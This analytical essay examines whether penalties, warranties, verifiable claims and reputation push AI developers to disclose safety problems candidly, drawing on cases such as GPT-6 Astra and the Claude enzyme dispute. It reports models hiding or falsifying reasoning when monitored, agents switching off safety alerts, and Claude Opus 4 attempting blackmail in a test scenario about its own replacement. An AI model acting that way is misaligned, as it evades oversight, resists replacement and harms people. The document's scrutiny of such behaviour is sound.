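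A small penalty may fail to deter false claims even if every one is detected. If a false safety claim won a developer a contract worth $10 million in profit, the maximum fine of $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53 would not be enough to deter the developer. Other losses, such as damages or lost customers, would have to make up the difference. The chance of detection depends partly on what outside evaluators can see and publish, and on whether employees feel safe reporting a false statement.

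Penalties make an assurance of safety informative by deterring some developers with bad results from giving it. Suppose that 80 of 100 developers have good results and 20 have bad ones. If all 100 say their models are safe, the chance that any one of them has a bad result is 20%. If penalties deter 15 of the 20 with bad results, 85 developers still give the assurance and only five of them have bad results, so the chance falls to about 6%.

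The calculation applies only to a company that knows the truth and is deciding whether to lie. A developer whose poor tests missed a danger will sincerely announce that its model is safe, and a penalty for lying won't stop it. A penalty for being wrong might lead it to test more carefully, or to replace a specific claim with a vague one. Outsiders also have to guess at the gain from lying, the penalty and the chance of detection. They should be most careful when a company has an unusual amount to gain, such as just before a stock market listing, because a penalty that normally deters false claims may then be too small.

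Grossman describes another way to make quality claims credible when nobody can check the quality. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. In his model, a buyer with a full warranty doesn't need to know the quality, and a seller who offers less arouses suspicion.

Suppose a developer promises to pay a hospital $1 million if the developer's agent leaks patient records. The promise costs the developer an average of $10,000 a year if the annual chance of a leak is 1%, and $100,000 if it is 10%. If the hospital will pay an extra $50,000 a year for the promise, making the promise is profitable only for the developer with the safer agent.

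Warranties suit ordinary failures much better than catastrophes. A warranty works only if someone notices the harm and traces it to the model, and the developer can pay. A company could not credibly promise to compensate everyone harmed by a biological attack, and money would not undo the deaths. If a hospital's patient records leak, a payment to the hospital does nothing for the patients unless the contract includes them.

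### Claims that outsiders can verify

Penalties give a company a reason to be honest, but readers have to trust that the penalties work. They need less of that trust if they can check the evidence themselves. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, examines how developers can make verifiable claims about the safety, security, fairness and privacy protection of their systems, and how well other people can assess those claims. Brundage and colleagues say a developer earns trust by providing evidence for its claims, and they call it trustworthy if it routinely provides enough.

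A developer can often make a claim easier to verify by making it more specific. For example, anyone who can see the August logs can check the claim "Our monitors covered 92% of internal agent tasks in August," while "We constantly monitor our agents" gives an outsider nothing to check. The developer could also let an outside evaluator choose 1,000 tasks at random and publish how many the monitors covered. The public would then no longer have to take the company's word for the percentage, though it would have to trust the evaluator and the completeness of the task list.

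Some evidence requires even less trust. Before running a test, a developer could write down its method and the score it would consider dangerous, then publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, a short string of characters computed from the text. Changing a single word would produce a different string. When the developer later releases the document, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text is unchanged. The developer could not have changed which score counts as dangerous after seeing the result, as it could if it published its reasoning only after the test.

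The fingerprint would not prove that the developer followed its own method. The developer could also write several plans with different danger lines and reveal only the one that suited the result. To prevent this, it would have to file every plan with an outside body that published how many it had received. As Milgrom pointed out, it is much easier to verify what a company reports than to verify that it has reported everything.

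Brundage and colleagues caution that verifiable claims are only part of trustworthy AI development, and that laws and their enforcement also matter greatly. A developer could publish well-documented claims about minor risks and none about serious ones, or prove that it passed a test that was too easy. So an outsider has to judge whether a claim is important as well as whether it is true.

Demanding proof of everything would also be a mistake. In an essay for the BBC series *A Point of View*, O'Neill warns that untrustworthy people withhold evidence, tamper with it or "smother it in glossy publicity", but she doesn't think intelligent trust requires guarantees or proofs. People routinely judge from incomplete evidence. For example, a hospital could let an agent summarise anonymised records on the basis of a plausible system card, but refuse it access to prescriptions until someone independent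 had tested it for that job.

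## Does reputation reward developers who disclose more?

Reputation pushes developers to disclose more only if people notice how much each developer discloses, prefer those that disclose more, and control something developers want. For example, a hospital that refuses to let an AI agent handle prescriptions without independent tests gives developers a commercial reason to arrange those tests. The common claim that reputation keeps developers honest assumes that such pressure is widespread, so that a company that hides its problems will lose customers, investors or staff.

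### What each audience can see, and what it has done

Business customers have good reason to care about disclosure, because a company that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks. Wan and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the scores in their 2025 Transparency Index, where the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points and the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30.

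But one of the four, Amazon, scored only 39, two points below Google. The other three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) don't make the most capable models, so they may be competing on openness instead. The scores also don't show whether customers bought more from the open companies. Sales figures, or tenders that award marks for disclosure, would be better evidence.

Twelve of the 13 developers published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results on release. This suggests that developers think capability results help sell their models more than risk results do. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks could also make lawsuits more likely.

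Transparency scores are also slow to reflect changes in how open a developer is. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published in October, reported scores for flagship models that the companies and the index team had chosen in May 2025. A developer that became more open in early 2026 would still have had its old score. Exame suggests that buyers use the index to prepare questions for suppliers, which works even when the scores are out of date.

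Investors react quickly to claims about capability. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system, although no peer-reviewed journal had published the work. There is less evidence that investors react to safety disclosures. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* notes that Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Any frontier developer could include the same warning, so it doesn't help investors tell a candid company from a secretive one.

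In premarket trading on 24 November 2026, Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time. The same day, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on alarm inside both companies. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* mentions both events but doesn't link them. Showing that the report caused the fall would require evidence that the fall began after publication and that Anthropic's shares fell more than those of other AI companies.

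Employees see more of what a developer does than any other audience, and they can leave. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) describes an open letter from a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees. The group called for more transparency and better protection for whistleblowers, and said OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Two senior researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the month before, and Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products. A company loses talent when people like these leave, but it can also end up with fewer employees who will object in the future.

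Lawmakers can use a developer's disclosure to ask for more information. A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote to Sam Altman about its risks. According to TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI*, he asked what risk standard OpenAI had used to approve the release and whether it had evaluated the model with US agencies. He set a deadline of 17 September and said OpenAI should stop offering the model if it couldn't show that people could monitor it well enough. But a letter from one senator has no legal force, and OpenAI was still updating Astra's system card five days after the deadline.

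The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The question covered US companies as a group, so the result can't show whether an open developer earns more trust than a secretive one. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026, so it can't show how they affected trust.

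A survey experiment could test whether the public rewards companies for disclosing flaws. One group would read that a company had reported a flaw in its own model, and a second would read that journalists had exposed the flaw. A third would read about the company with no mention of a flaw. If the first group trusted the company more than the second did, the public would be giving it some credit for candour. If the third group trusted it most, the company would still have been better off if nobody had found out about the flaw.

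### Why do the largest developers finish mid-table?

Five of the companies in the 2025 index belong to the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They scored between 31 and 46, while the full range was 14 to 95. On those scores they took fourth to seventh place and ninth, with DeepSeek one point ahead of Meta. (One passage of the paper gives slightly lower scores for Anthropic and Meta and puts Meta eighth.)

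This is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the 13 ranks were random, five companies named in advance would all land within six adjacent places about 3% of the time (41 of 1,287 combinations). The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the researchers compared several groupings of companies and at least one was likely to look striking by chance.

Wan and colleagues conjecture that major companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. They know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, although some members disclose very similar things. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied.

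The five companies could also finish in the middle without caring about their rank. They face similar copyright lawsuits and keep similar secrets about computing power, which lowers their scores on how they build their models. They can afford staff to write detailed usage policies, which raises their scores. Compared with the other companies, the five did considerably worse on the inputs to their models and slightly better on how people use them.

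Past scores offer mixed support for the conjecture. AI21 Labs rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, and Amazon from 12 to 39, as one would expect if a low rank embarrassed them. But among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta fell from the highest score in 2023 to the lowest in 2025. Low ranks evidently don't worry every company enough to change its behaviour. Mistral scored 18 in 2025 and came last in the Future of Life Institute's ranking in July 2026. It told AFP that the Institute's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

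The index team could test the conjecture by telling a random half of the companies their draft rank when it sends them all their draft scores. If rank matters to companies, those that learn they are near the bottom should add more information than low scorers who see only their score, and those that learn they are in the middle should add little. With only 13 companies, the team would have to repeat this over several editions.

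If one of the five suddenly scored 70, the others would look worse by comparison, and their response would be another test. They would probably disclose more if they care about their rank, but not if lawsuits and trade secrets explain their scores.

### Four disputed claims

Reputation might work better in particular disputes than through annual scores. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that a version of one of the models, Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote which. That version, which Meta said in small print it had optimised for conversation, was not the one it had released.

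Users soon noticed the difference because they could download and try the released model. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and then ranked the released version 32nd. It also tightened its rules for entries, which affected other developers too. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

The dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was about missing information on who paid for it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI, the research group that made the benchmark, disclosed the same day that OpenAI had funded it. In January 2025 a contractor complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

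Epoch apologised and explained that its contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership earlier. It said OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, it scored about 10%, but the model, the computing power and the problem set all differed from those in OpenAI's test. Epoch suffered most of the damage to reputation, although OpenAI gained from the impressive score.

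OpenAI itself disclosed the bad news about GPT-6 Astra. It promoted the model at launch as the most intelligent and best-aligned in the world, but reported in the system card a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model's written reasoning. In one evaluation, Astra wrote less of its reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) notes that executives did not mention the problem when they publicized the launch.

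The disclosure was also partly prompted by press coverage. Shortly before the release, The Information had reported that OpenAI built Astra partly with a technique that hides some of the model's reasoning. OpenAI disputed the report. According to TVN24's *Modele AI coraz trudniej monitorować*, it acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but said this was not deliberate. OpenAI still deserves credit for publishing its own test results, which outsiders could not have produced. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

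Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale called the reduced view into models' reasoning more serious than the Hugging Face attack. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, wrote that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. But the release went ahead, and Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough by itself to keep models' reasoning monitorable. Critics also had little time to apply pressure beforehand, since OpenAI published the card on the day of the release.

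The enzyme case concerns how much of a discovery Anthropic can credit to Claude. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had identified an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that about 950 AI agents searched more than 200,000 enzymes and found a promising candidate after about 21 hours. Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its unpublished findings with Claude.

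Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not access them. These statements could all be true even if Mestre found the system first, because he hadn't published his finding. NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work.

Other scientists can look for the pattern in the DNA data and test what the enzyme does, but they can't check how Claude found it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not describe the precise prompts it used. Publishing the prompts and the agents' logs would show how much direction the scientists gave. An outside evaluator could also search Claude's training data for distinctive passages from Mestre's drafts, if Mestre agreed to share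 them.

Anthropic lost at least one user over the dispute. Mestre said he was winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

| Case | Claim | Evidence released | Challenge | Response | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (2025) | Second place on a leaderboard | A note in small print about a customised version | The released version behaved differently and ranked 32nd | Meta denied training on test questions | Stricter rules for leaderboard entries |
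| FrontierMath (2024–25) | o3 solved about 25% of the problems | A score, with the funding disclosed the same day | Many contributors had not known who was paying | Epoch apologised and described OpenAI's access | Epoch's own test of the public o3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Most intelligent and best-aligned model | Test results showing that its reasoning was harder to monitor | Researchers and a senator objected | OpenAI said the change was not deliberate | More scrutiny, but the release went ahead |
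| Enzymes (2026) | Claude found a new system with little human direction | A research document without the precise prompts | A Copenhagen group said it had found the system first | Anthropic denied using his conversations | Origin still disputed; one researcher left |

Outsiders settled the Llama 4 dispute within days because they could run the model themselves. In the other cases, they depended at least partly on what a company or its partner chose to tell them. A developer has less reason to worry that exaggerating a claim will hurt its reputation if it expects that nobody can check the claim.

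### Proofs that anyone can check

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, which it described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the ones before. If the proof passes, a mathematician who thinks OpenAI is dishonest can still accept the result.

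The mathematician also has to check first that the theorem written in Lean isn't weaker than the one described in English, for example because it covers only a special case, and that the proof doesn't rely on an unproved assumption. Both problems would be visible in the published files, so again nobody needs to take OpenAI's word. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and experts will have to check those by reading them.

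Readers can't tell from a formal proof how the model produced it. The same proof could come from a model that solved the problem alone in an hour, or from one that made 10,000 attempts with hints from a mathematician. They also can't tell from 722 manuscripts how often the model succeeds. It produced a manuscript for 72% of problems if it tried 1,000, but for less than 1% if it tried 100,000.

As with the enzymes, people can also dispute who deserves the credit. The Irish Times reports that after OpenAI researchers claimed to have solved a long-standing mathematical puzzle, a leading mathematician said he had been using the company's AI to work on it for some time. A correct proof doesn't settle whether his work helped the model find it. OpenAI could answer part of the question by publishing the prompts, the number of attempts and the problems the model failed to solve, but outsiders would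 still have to trust that the records were complete.

### What unnamed insiders add

Employees can sometimes disclose what a company leaves out. The November report by Mills cites more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They say both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models have reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some sources think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

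The number of sources is good evidence that the worry extends beyond a few disgruntled people, but weaker evidence about the models. If 24 people heard about the same alarming test at the same meeting, their accounts amount to one observation, but if six of them had each run a different test, their agreement would be much stronger evidence. Readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth because the article doesn't identify the models, tests or dates.

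The 24 sources also don't show how common the worry is. If the two companies together employed 8,000 people, 24 would be 0.3% of the staff. Worried employees are probably also more likely to talk to a reporter. Some of the sources may not be employees, since Mills also spoke to people outside the companies.

Part of the account fits what the companies have published. OpenAI had reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and that its agents had switched off safety alerts. These reports make the claim about hidden reasoning more credible, but they don't confirm the stronger claim that some models may be impossible to control.

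The companies did not deny the report in the statements Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither statement addresses several employees' claim that executives are out of touch with the risks.

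Named witnesses are easier to assess. Five former OpenAI employees signed the 2024 letter by name, so readers could look up their past jobs and judge what they might have seen. But former employees know less about current models, and the current OpenAI employees who endorsed the letter stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 probably made staff more cautious, whatever the reason for it. Reporters could make anonymous testimony more useful by stating how many sources saw a test themselves and whether documents support their account, as long as this didn't identify anyone.

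Lawmakers took the Axios report seriously. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. A hearing could protect witnesses better than an article can, and a committee could request the test records.

### Do developers pay for candour?

Thorough testing, like close monitoring, can bring a developer worse headlines than its less careful rivals get. In May 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a fictional scenario that the company had invented to find out how the model might misbehave. The model read emails saying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, and it often tried to blackmail him. News stories about a blackmailing AI followed, while rivals that published no such test gave reporters nothing similar to write about.

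What a developer discloses can also be used against it in court. California's lawsuit cites incidents that OpenAI reported itself, as well as conduct that others uncovered. Disclosure might lead to government restrictions as well. NDTV reports that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a few trusted organisations in April 2026 because of its cyber abilities, and that by 12 June the US government had barred the company, on national security grounds, from releasing it to foreigners. The government lifted the ban on 30 June. NDTV doesn't report that Anthropic's openness led to the ban, and officials could have learned of the model's abilities in other ways. But a rival might still conclude that disclosing less is safer.

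So far, the risk to their reputations hasn't stopped the leading developers from disclosing problems. Davies and Bearman note Google DeepMind's report that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though the company said the model's reasoning remained legible. OpenAI had already been criticised for a similar admission, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its own models. We can't tell from these examples how many developers kept quiet, because a company deterred from disclosing would leave no public record of its decision.

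As with lying, whether a developer gains by hiding a problem depends on the chance of exposure, but it also depends on how much the developer would lose by disclosing it. If a developer would lose 6 units of business by publishing a bad result and 30 by being caught hiding it, it loses less on average by hiding the result when the chance of exposure is below 20%. Halving the loss from publishing would lower that threshold to 10%, and so would doubling the loss from being caught. Critics who want more disclosure therefore have as much reason to go easier on developers who disclose problems as to punish those who hide them.

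Candour would be less risky for developers if they all answered the same questions at the same time. A result that looks alarming alone may look ordinary beside four others, and a developer that didn't answer would stand out. Davies and Bearman argue that shared disclosure would also help with a coordination problem, in which each developer may hesitate to take on the burden of keeping its models' reasoning readable unless it knows that its competitors are doing the same.

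In US aviation, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. AI regulators could similarly reduce a fine for a developer that promptly reported an incident nobody else had noticed. They shouldn't waive the fine entirely in serious cases, because a developer that could avoid all consequences by reporting an incident would have less reason to prevent it. The reduction also shouldn't affect what the developer owes to anyone it harmed.

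Customers could do more than regulators to make disclosure profitable. A hospital could require each bidder to disclose its known failures, exclude any that refuse, and judge the rest on how they handled those failures. Choosing the bidder with the shortest list would reward the company that had done the least to look for failures.
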